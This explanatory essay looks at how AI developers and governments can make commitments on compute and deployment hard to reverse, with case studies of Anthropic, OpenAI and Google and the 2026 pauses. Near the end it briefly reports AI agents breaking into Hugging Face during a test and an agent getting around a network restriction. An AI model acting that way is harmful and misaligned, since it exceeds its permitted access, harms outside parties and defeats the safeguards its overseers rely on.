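# How to make commitments about AI compute and deployment hard to reverse

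## What makes a commitment hard to reverse

AI developers and governments make promises about computing power and the systems built with it. A company may reserve some of its chips for safety research. A state may agree not to train systems above a certain size, and either may promise not to release a system until it passes a test. Many of these promises are voluntary statements that whoever made them can withdraw at will, and several developers have withdrawn or weakened theirs. Making a commitment hard to reverse means arranging, when the promise is made, for a later change of mind to be slow or expensive, to need someone else's agreement, or to have no effect.

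Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. They measure it in chips, chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) or operations (single arithmetic steps). Training uses compute to produce model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which are stored as files. Deployment means putting the model to use, whether inside the company, through a paid service or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. A company can switch off a service, but it cannot retrieve weights that others have downloaded. Anyone who has the weights may also be able to remove the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, as the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, pointed out in a 2024 primer on AI commitments.

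### Three kinds of promise

Some promises dedicate a resource to a purpose, such as a tenth of a company's chip-hours to safety research. Keeping such a promise takes work every week, and the easiest way to break it is to let the allocation slip. Other promises rule out a use, such as training above some number of operations or publishing a model's weights. These take no effort to keep, but a single act breaks them, and nobody can undo the publication of weights.

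The remaining kind is a promise to act if a condition is met. A Carnegie Endowment primer gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and it delays deployment or development until it does. In the main example, the capability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer whose model can do this may deploy it only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store the weights only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them. If the developer can meet neither condition, it should not keep the model.

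A conditional promise depends on tests of whether a model has the capability in question. A model that looks harmless in testing may show the capability when someone prompts it differently or gives it better tools, so whoever runs and interprets the tests has a lot of influence over whether the promise ever takes effect. The primer recommends leaving a buffer by requiring the safeguards once tests suggest that the capability is near. It also notes that conditional promises appeal to people who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive, because those who think it will come late or not at all foresee little expense beyond running the tests. This makes the promise easy to sign, but it also means that much of the burden comes years later, perhaps for people who never expected to bear it.

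### Why sincere promises break

Even a determined and honest person can fail to keep a promise, because the plan that is best today stops being best once other people have acted on it. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrated it with a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build there, and says it will not pay for dams. But people expect that protecting the houses will be the sensible policy once they are standing, so they build, and the army engineers then build the dams. In the underlying two-period model, welfare S depends on the policies π₁ and π₂ and on the public's decisions x₁ and x₂, and x₁ depends partly on the π₂ that people expect. A government that waits until period two takes x₁ as given and picks the best π₂. A government that could fix π₂ at the start would also count its effect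 on x₁, which adds the term (∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)], where X₁ and X₂ are the rules by which the public decides. The two governments choose the same policy only if that term is zero. An AI developer can be in the same position. Its pledge to hold back a model may persuade a legislature to leave the industry alone or a researcher to take a job. Once they have done so, the developer has had much of the benefit of the pledge but still bears the burden of keeping it.

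Kydland and Prescott's remedy was to follow rules, which leaves open how to make a rule binding. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, had already worked on that question and argued that a negotiator can gain by giving up freedom of choice. His example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. Announcing a limit of $16,000 doesn't work, because the seller knows he would go higher. So the buyer makes an enforceable, recorded bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Giving way would now gain him less than $4,000 and lose him $5,000, so the seller can see that he won't do it. Schelling wrote mainly about gaining an advantage over an opponent, but he applied the same reasoning to promises that benefit the other side. The "right" to be sued, which textbooks list among the privileges of corporations, is valuable because without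 it nobody would lend to a company or sign a contract with it. A pledge on an AI developer's website will usually give outsiders no comparable means of enforcement.

In the standard example of self-binding, Homer's Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. This is a precommitment device, an arrangement made now that removes a later option or makes it harder to choose. Many writers have described constitutions the same way, as a people's protection against its own predictable mistakes. Elster (2000), in *Ulysses Unbound*, backed away from that view. He had come to think that in politics people mostly try to bind others, and he pointed out that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears. His point also applies to AI, because a board that locks up compute is largely binding the managers who come after it, and a leading developer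 that proposes a cap on training may chiefly be binding its rivals. Pelc (2026), in an essay also called *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates know whether to trust the Ulysses who gave the order or the one begging to be untied. Managers who want to drop an old promise will say that they have learned something since making it, which will sometimes be true.

### When self-interest keeps the promise

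Suppose that reversing a promise would gain a company G, that it would lose L if somebody penalised the reversal, and that it puts the chance of the penalty at p. A company that cares only about its own expected gain keeps the promise when

p × L > G.

Suppose breaking a promise would gain a company $2 billion (G) and expose it to a $5 billion loss (L) with probability p. If p is 0.3, the expected loss is $1.5 billion, which is less than the gain, so the promise fails. If p is 0.5, the expected loss is $2.5 billion and the promise holds. The break-even probability is G/L, or 0.4 in this example. Schelling's house buyer is well above his break-even probability because his bet is enforceable and on record, which puts p close to 1.

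The three quantities are hard to estimate, and they change. G tends to be highest when the promise matters most. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) mentions the pressure on countries in a pandemic to renege on agreements to share supplies, and developers in a race could face similar pressure over compute. If G rises from $2 billion to $4 billion, p must exceed 0.8, and if G rises above $5 billion, no probability is high enough.

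The chance of a penalty, p, is the chance that somebody notices the breach multiplied by the chance that somebody then acts on it. If each is 0.6, p is 0.36 and the $5 billion penalty does not deter. A designer cannot simply raise L to compensate. Schelling argued that a threat is too large only when its size makes it hard to believe, and gave foreign aid as an example. Cutting off all aid hurts both sides so badly that the recipient may not take the threat seriously, while a small cut for each small misuse of funds is believable. A regulator might likewise hesitate to bankrupt a developer over diverted chips, but would probably collect a fine that grows with each month of diversion.

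L does not have to be money. Schelling argues that many agreements last only because each side values future dealings more than the gain from cheating once. The value of future dealings is probably the main support for voluntary AI promises today. It looks weakest when the stakes are highest, because a developer that expects its next model to settle the competition for good has little reason to care whether anyone trusts it afterwards.

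### Six routes of reversal

The test assumes that everyone can tell when a reversal has happened. Open repeal is the most conspicuous way to escape a promise, but there are others. The table uses the example of a company that has promised a tenth of its compute to safety research.

| Route | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open repeal | The promiser announces that the promise no longer applies | The board publishes a new policy without the clause |
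| Quiet redefinition | The words stay and their meaning shifts | Managers begin to count routine product testing as safety research |
| Non-performance | The promise stands and nobody carries it out | The safety team's requests for chips sit in a queue |
| Substitution of an unbound asset | The promiser keeps to the terms for the asset they name and moves the real activity to another | The tenth applies to an old data centre, while new chips go to a site that the promise does not mention |
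| Change of owner or structure | Control passes to someone who never made the promise | The company transfers its chips to an affiliate and rents them back |
| Override by a court or government | An outside authority cancels the promise or makes it unlawful to keep | A ministry requisitions the reserved chips for military work |

Quiet redefinition and non-performance lower p without changing L, so they appeal to a company that would never dare to repeal a commitment openly. Schelling described in 1956 how a party that wants to retreat looks for a reinterpretation of its original commitment that the other side can accept. Vague terms such as "proportionate contributions" and "safety research" make this easier because they can mean several things.

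His advice was to tie the bargain to something observable, even if it isn't exactly what the parties care about, as when a firm pays a salesman on sales because it cannot measure his effort. For compute, this suggests counting logged chip-hours on a named list of projects and avoiding terms like "serious effort". Kydland and Prescott likewise wanted rules simple enough that any deviation would be obvious. However, a company can meet a chip-hour requirement with useless work.

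Substitution and changes of ownership need a different remedy, because a company can use them to escape a commitment while still obeying its wording. The drafter has to decide whether the commitment applies to particular chips, to a share of whatever the company controls, or to anyone who later acquires either. If a government overrides the commitment, a penalty on the company does not deter the government and may punish a company that wanted to keep its word.

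### Four sources of difficulty

A reversal can be hard because of its cost, because of delay, because someone else must consent, or because it is physically impossible.

The p × L test measures cost. The weakness of relying on cost is that most penalties are paid to another party, who can agree to waive them. Schelling saw this problem in his own example, in which a buyer bets a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000 for a house. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing. Schelling suggested spreading the bet over so many people that it would be too expensive to bring them all into the negotiation. He also imagined institutions that would hold such claims as a business and depend on a reputation for never renegotiating.

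A required delay lets a company reverse a commitment, but only after a notice period. Kydland and Prescott proposed that Congress legislate rules for monetary and fiscal policy that would take effect only after two years, which they thought would make discretionary policy "all but impossible". A temptation that comes with one product launch or funding round may well pass within two years, and a notice period gives outsiders time to object. But the notice period never starts if the company stops allocating the chips without announcing it.

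A commitment is harder to reverse when the promiser needs someone else's consent to change it. Schelling gives the examples of trucks with signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm and lock, and a Yale rule that stopped instructors from changing a grade once it was on record. A buyer's agent can hold firm at $16,000 if only the board can authorise more and the board cannot meet for months, which combines consent with delay. The protection depends on how independent the person who must agree is. A trustee whom the company appoints, pays and can dismiss adds little protection. Ulysses also depended on consent, because his crew could have untied him at any moment.

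A commitment needs no enforcer if breaking it is physically impossible. Schelling wrote that two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to destroy its usefulness. After that, neither p nor L matters for that island, and no court order or new owner can bring the option back. But the countries can still look for another island. Similarly, a company that has permanently disabled some chips for large training runs can buy others without breaking its promise, unless the promise also covers replacements.

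A commitment that is impossible to reverse also binds the promiser when the promise was a mistake. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, list rigidity and mistaken commitments among the dangers of commitment between AI agents, and the concern also applies to companies and states. One response is to write the exceptions in beforehand. As the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains, a rule can always refuse flood relief, or it can set in advance a different response to each situation. Kydland and Prescott allowed for emergencies in their proposal for slow rule changes. Somebody then has to decide what counts as an emergency, and if the promiser decides, the exception gives it another way out of the commitment.

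## How AI developers' commitments have been undone

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a promise with an exception of this kind, and Anthropic itself decided when the exception applied. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed it to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic never invoked the exception, but it removed the promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

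### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model that could help someone make biological weapons, for example, required the stricter ASL-3 measures against misuse and theft. In the central sentence, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the safety procedures.

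According to the company's 2023 announcement, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees. The board did not need the trustees' agreement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps this rule and also allows the company to publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so outsiders are not guaranteed time to object beforehand.

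Anthropic had been loosening the pledge for some time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, traces how the exception grew. In the first version, it covered an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer on the way to causing a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it covered any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, but it would also have to press the US government to regulate.

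Other edits drew less attention. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. In March 2025 it dropped that promise as needlessly complex. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3 safeguards, it amended a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic (2026) records the change in its public version log and calls it minor. The company reasoned that the dangers at that level came mostly from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and hardly at all from theft by a few employees. That may well be right, but the edit still quietly redefined the commitment, because "ASL-3 security" kept its name while it came to require less.

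Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, openly repealed earlier commitments. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it recommends for the whole industry, and most of the demanding safeguards are now recommendations. Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until it can do the same.

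The new version also requires Anthropic to produce a risk report every three to six months and publish a roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic says these goals are not hard commitments. By July 2026 the company had revised the policy four more times. One revision gave the trustees the power to approve outside reviewers of the risk reports. Another required that at least 200 staff see the unredacted reports, instead of everyone with regular clearance.

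Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement of version 3.0. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, one company could not meet the highest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had described the security needed against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

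Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, adds an insider's reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds, its own policy would force it to pause or slow down. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. This makes conditional promises hard to design, because a heavier consequence strengthens the promise on paper but also gives the people who run the tests a stronger motive to conclude that a model hasn't crossed the threshold.

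Karnofsky also says that the old policy worked where its demands were achievable. He credits it with getting many departments to cooperate on making Claude resist attempts to extract weapons advice, and he believes they would not have done so without a similar policy. By the earlier test, there was still little to gain from breaking the promise, because nobody had yet had to give up a model to keep it.

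The critics mostly complain that people had been led to believe the policy was binding. Mowshowitz (2026) collects examples in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, had told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that the sceptic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, reports that employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy would hold the company to its commitments even if it later wanted to abandon them. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for this impression but points out that the policy had always allowed revision. Habryka thinks that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to drop it, but that the company should still answer for breaking a promise.

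Karnofsky disputes that Anthropic could revise its policy at any time, because he began pushing for the change in February 2025 and it took a year. This is some evidence that the policy was hard to change, but the delay came from the time colleagues needed to agree. Managers in more of a hurry could have changed it faster without breaking any rule.

### OpenAI's fifth of its compute

OpenAI's best-known promise about compute ended without an announcement. In July 2023, the company set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the next four years. When it announced this, OpenAI named no one outside management who had to approve a change, and no one who would check the allocation.

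In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Later that month *Fortune* reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to the promised fifth and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its other research, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. Neither statement gave a figure for the compute the team had received.

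OpenAI did not keep its promise to the team, and the wording made the promise easy to break. In July 2023, the company promised a fifth of the computing it had secured "to date", over four years. Suppose that it had secured 100,000 chips by then (an invented number). If the team had a fifth of them, or 20,000 chips, for all four years, it would receive 80,000 chip-years of computing. But a manager could also read the promise as a fifth of one year's computing, spread over four years. The team would then receive 20,000 chip-years, or 5,000 chips at a time. The announcement does not rule out this second reading. The words "to date" also limited the promise to computing secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company bought more chips.

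*Fortune*'s report relies on unnamed sources, and OpenAI may have counted safety work by other teams towards the total. OpenAI published no accounts of the allocation, so outsiders can't check. They learned of the dispute because people left and talked, but relying on that is a poor way to enforce a promise that can be broken gradually, week by week. OpenAI later changed its corporate structure, but the team had already been gone for more than a year.

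### Google's pledges on weapons and surveillance

In June 2018, after thousands of employees had protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, Google published AI principles that ruled out certain applications. These included weapons whose principal purpose is to injure people, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google said it would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training. Its managers had written the principles and could change them, and Google said in the 2018 announcement that it was willing to adapt as it learned.

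On 4 February 2025 Google published new principles without its list of prohibitions. In a post that day, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and senior vice president James Manyika wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. Instead of the prohibitions, Google now promises human oversight, due diligence and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and says it will proceed where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. Human Rights Watch objected that Google had given up red lines it had set for itself, and argued that this was why voluntary principles could not replace binding law.

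This was another open repeal, and it is harder to show that Google has broken the replacement. Outsiders could tell whether Google had built a weapon, but Google now judges for itself whether the benefits of a targeting system substantially outweigh its risks, so a critic who disagrees can't point to a breach. Employees' protest had produced the old list, and they had been able to hold the company to it, at least in argument.

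### When rivals do not make the same promise

Google and Anthropic both cited competition, and Anthropic explained its reasoning more fully. It argued that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do, so if one careful company stopped while the others carried on, dangerous systems would arrive almost as soon. The careful company would also lose its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models, and the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. An Anthropic executive told *TIME*, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

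Williams and Freund, who disliked the new policy at first, came to agree with much of this. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep a commitment it won't follow. If Anthropic had kept the pledge and relied on the exception, it would have had a reason to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. They had also never thought a pause was likely. They worry that other companies, many of which modelled their policies on Anthropic's, will weaken their promises without publishing anything in exchange.

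A pause might also do some good even if nobody joins it. Williams and Freund suggest that it would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and could have prompted governments to act. Karnofsky doubts this. As long as the evidence of danger is ambiguous, he expects a company that stopped alone to look "deluded and over-alarmist" and its competitors to find it easier to raise money and recruit. He thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, but doesn't believe anyone can specify them well enough in advance to promise one.

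Mowshowitz replies, "If your commitment is conditional on the actions of others, you should say that." The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy did so in part, with an exception that applied when another developer was first to pass a threshold without adequate safeguards. But under version 3.0, Anthropic may be the first to pass one. The old exception also required Anthropic to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and to make the case for regulation. Anthropic rewrote the policy before any threshold forced it to act, so it never had to do this under the old terms, although its new risk reports must cover some of the same ground.

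Competition may justify dropping a promise, but that does not address Mowshowitz's point about how the promise was drafted. An unconditional promise wins a company more support than a conditional one. People who took jobs at Anthropic, or stopped criticising it, because they thought it would pause alone might have asked for more if it had promised to pause only if others did. Anthropic already had obvious rivals in 2023, so it can't easily say that it discovered them later. Karnofsky says in his defence that he always regarded the original as a first draft, and would have pushed for a far less ambitious one if he had expected people to treat it as fixed.

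When a commitment depends on what rivals do, somebody has to find out whether they have met the condition. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which of its two situations it is in and will have to use its best judgement. The second situation also requires strong safety measures from all the relevant competitors. If there are five of them and each independently has an 80% chance of having such measures, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A promise like this lapses easily, because one competitor without strong measures is enough to release any company that made it.

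At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed not to develop or deploy a model "at all" if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. The agreement, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), makes no exception for what competitors do. However, each organisation sets its own thresholds and may change its approach as long as it explains the changes publicly, so a company that raises its thresholds and publishes its reasons can claim to have kept its word.

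### Scoring companies on their 2023 promises

Most promises attract little attention after they are signed. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on safety, but nobody set up a way to monitor compliance.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check whether the companies had kept their commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and scored all sixteen companies on each. A company got a point only if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers scored every item independently.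 They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80.0% and Google at 76.7%. Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed that September. Both groups had more than fifteen months before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers were already doing more of what the commitments required. If so, the scores are weak evidence about whether signing changed any company's behaviour.

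The companies scored worst on the security of model weights, with eleven of the sixteen getting zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results, and the lower figure fits its other numbers. Each company could get one point on each of three indicators, so 48 points were available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft got two each. Google and Amazon must have got one each, because they scored above zero and below the top three. The total is therefore 8 out of 48, or 16.7%.

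A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons for not disclosing how it protects its model weights. High scores can also be misleading. The commitment to label AI-generated audio and images averaged 92.2%, partly because companies that made no such products got full marks. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams. OpenAI did not, even though it had the highest total score and had promised one of its safety teams a fifth of its compute.

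Vague wording made the scoring harder. The companies had committed "generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children, and Wang and colleagues gave credit for any reasonable step toward these goals, even when a company was also doing something that worked against them. They recommend that future commitments name a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also suggest that each company publish a report on what it has done, perhaps six months after signing. These changes would make non-performance visible and leave less room for redefinition.

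### The pauses and the accord of 2026

In the summer of 2026, developers paused some of their training, though no earlier promise obliged them to. In July, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it then paused part of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, after an agent got around a network restriction, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training once it was confident that it had additional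 safeguards.

Karnofsky had written that he did not believe any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. The pauses are consistent with his view, since they were mostly short and followed incidents, but they show that a company can stop expensive work while its rivals carry on, at least for a few weeks. Each company chose when its pause began, what it covered and what would count as safe enough to end it. No company had promised a pause of any particular length, so each could resume at any time without breaking its word.

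On 12 September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind endorsed a slower pace of development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, their statements were a bid to capture their regulators. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had attached a condition this time, writing that American companies could slow down only as much as their lead over Chinese projects allowed. That meets Mowshowitz's demand to state the condition at the start, but it leaves open who measures the lead.

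On 29 September the leaders of six companies and President Trump signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. It makes each company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The companies promise to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and attempts to hack other systems, and to give an internal team the power to make sure the controls work. The Associated Press reported that the accord also provides for an external auditor. Trump called the commitment morally binding, but it is not legally enforceable.

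The 2023 commitments had no auditor. Having one will make breaches easier to notice if the auditor can see the relevant records and report what it finds. But the only penalty is still damage to the company's reputation, so even an auditor who catches every breach will not stop a company that expects the gains from an early release to outweigh that damage.

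## How land, chips, computing time and software differ

OpenAI promised its safety team a fixed amount of computing, which matters less as a company grows. A field donated for a public park, by contrast, will be the same size in fifty years, and anyone who walks past can see whether it is still a park. Chips wear out, unused computing time is lost, and software can be copied, so a method that works for land may fail for any of them.

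The table compares six things a commitment might cover. An owner can "replace" an asset if something outside the commitment would serve the same purpose.

| Asset | Can anyone copy it? | Can the owner move it? | Can the owner replace it? | Does it wear out? | Can outsiders see it? | Can the owner prove its destruction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | No | No | Yes, with another site | No | Yes | Nobody can destroy it |
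| Data-centre building | Only by building another | No | Yes, slowly and at great expense | Slowly | Usually | Yes |
| Chips | No, and few firms can make them | Yes | Yes, with newer ones | Yes, and they fall behind sooner | In bulk, but not one by one | Yes, for chips that inspectors have counted |
| Computing time | No | Yes, from one job to another at once | Yes, by renting more | It expires hour by hour | Only through logs or meters | There is nothing to destroy |
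| Model weights | Yes, perfectly and almost for free | Yes, over a network | Yes, by retraining | No, though newer models overtake them | No | For one copy, but not for all copies |
| Running service | Yes, with the weights and some chips | Yes, between data centres | Yes, with another model | It stops without power and upkeep | If it is public | The end of a public service, but not of internal use |

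### What outsiders can see

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is easier to control than any other input to AI. Large collections of chips are hard to hide, whoever holds them can stop others from using them, and anyone with access can count them. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips. The paper rates compute high on all these properties but trained models low on how easily outsiders can detect or measure them.

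The buildings stand out mainly because of their power supply. By the paper's figures, 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Even so, *AI data centers*, a public tracker from the research institute Epoch AI, covers 86 sites with only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Satellite images also can't show what the chips inside are doing, so an outsider needs the operator's records to find out.

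Chips are much harder to track once they have been shipped. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but the trade records can't prove it. Inspectors who watch a shredder destroy 10,000 numbered chips can be sure those chips are gone, but they may know nothing about another 10,000 that were never listed.

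A commitment about a data centre can also fail because the user changes, even if the chips stay where they are. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that xAI agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre and part of a second site to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. If xAI had promised to limit what it trained, that promise would not have bound Anthropic. A restriction on the site itself might have, but xAI could then have moved the chips elsewhere.

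OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so they could not give away those chips. They have a contractual right to computing time and can assign some of it to a purpose, but only for as long as the contract lasts. A cloud company that owns the chips could make a longer commitment, although courts have been more willing to enforce permanent restrictions on land than on movable goods.

Computing time is lost if nobody uses it, so a company that gives its safety team too little for a month has to find extra capacity to make up for it. But the company can't take back hours the team has already used. A promise of computing time therefore becomes irreversible only as the company delivers it, and the undelivered part needs protection. That protection depends on metering, because a manager can switch a chip from safety research to product work without any visible change.

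### How a fixed stock erodes

Suppose a company permanently sets aside chips that supply 10% of its computing. If the performance of its whole fleet then grows 2.5 times a year, those chips will supply

0.1 ÷ 2.5⁴ ≈ 0.0026

of the total after four years, or about 0.26%. The company has taken nothing back, and an auditor who counted the chips would find every one of them in place.

The growth rate comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which uses data on about 500 machines. In that data, the performance of the leading machines grew by a factor of 2.5 a year between 2019 and 2025 (90% confidence interval: 2.4 to 2.7). The calculation is only an illustration, because a leading supercomputer is not a company's whole fleet. Other measures of growth give different results, as the next table shows for a stock that starts at 10%.

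| What grew | Growth per year | Share left after two years | Share left after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Nvidia AI chips since 2019 (Epoch AI) | 2.3 times | 1.9% | 0.36% |
| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 (Pilz and colleagues) | 2.5 times | 1.6% | 0.26% |
| AI chips from all major designers since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 3.3 times | 0.9% | 0.08% |
| OpenAI's compute, 2023–2025 (Epoch AI) | About 4 times | 0.6% | 0.04% |

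The last row is closest to a real company's fleet. Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's published power figures that the company had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later. A tenth of the 2023 stock would have been about 0.6% of the 2025 stock. No company is likely to quadruple its compute every year for long. Epoch AI expects that once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, growth at that pace would require global spending on them to more than double annually. If growth slows, a fixed stock's share of the fleet will shrink more slowly, but a share that has already fallen below 1% will not recover.

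### A number, a share or a budget

A promise to hand over a set number of chips is the easiest to check, but it erodes in the way just described. It also gives the company a reason to hand over its worst chips. One remedy is to state the amount in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calculates these by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the H100's figure, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100s.

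A promise of a share keeps up with growth if the drafter chooses the right unit. "A tenth of our chips" is not good enough, because newer chips are more powerful. Pilz and colleagues found that the number of chips in leading machines and the performance of each chip both grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If a company's fleet grew the same way and the company never retired a chip, then when the fleet was a tenth of its current size, new chips were about a tenth as powerful as new chips are now. The company could keep a promise to give its safety team a tenth of its chips by handing over the oldest tenth, which supplies only about 1% of its computing.

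Counting operations avoids this problem but leaves a smaller one, because chips with the same operation count can differ in how many AI agents they can run. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times. New chips' ability to run agents has evidently improved more than their operation counts have. A safety team with a tenth of the operations, all on old chips, might be able to run well under a tenth of the agents.

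A share also needs a known total. Epoch AI puts the compute of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, at between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents, so a tenth could be anywhere from 100,000 to 250,000. The range is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products. OpenAI publishes more, but its total still depends on whether it includes the chips that Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models, which Epoch AI thinks might add 25%. The agreement has to specify which chips count when the parties sign it, since a company that can redefine the total later can reduce the amount of compute in a tenth.

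A budget is easy to audit because accountants already track money, and unlike a stock of chips, it buys newer hardware every year. Epoch AI estimates that since 2023 a dollar has bought about 49% more chip performance each year. At that rate, a fixed budget would buy nearly five times as much performance in its fifth year as in its first. But it would shrink relative to the company's own spending. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending at the largest cloud companies is growing by about 70% a year, so a fixed budget that started at 10% of such spending would be about 1.2% of it after four years. If the safety team rents its computing, it may not benefit from cheaper hardware, because rental prices rose by around 30% in 2026. A company that owns the chips could also charge its own safety team any hourly price it chose.

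Of the three, a share of operations lasts best and a number of chips is easiest to verify. A company can combine them by promising a share of its operations and a minimum number of H100-equivalents, so that it cannot escape the commitment by hiding its total operations. The minimum would matter most if the company's fleet shrank, which is also when managers would most want the chips back.

### How long chips last

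Chips also age, and people, mostly investors, disagree about how fast. Investors care because a company that spreads a chip's cost over more years reports higher profits in the meantime. SiliconANGLE gives six years as the emerging accounting standard. Fortune (2025) reports that the investor Michael Burry regards such schedules as a kind of fraud and expects large technology companies to understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The research firm Alpine Macro replied that these fears were overstated.

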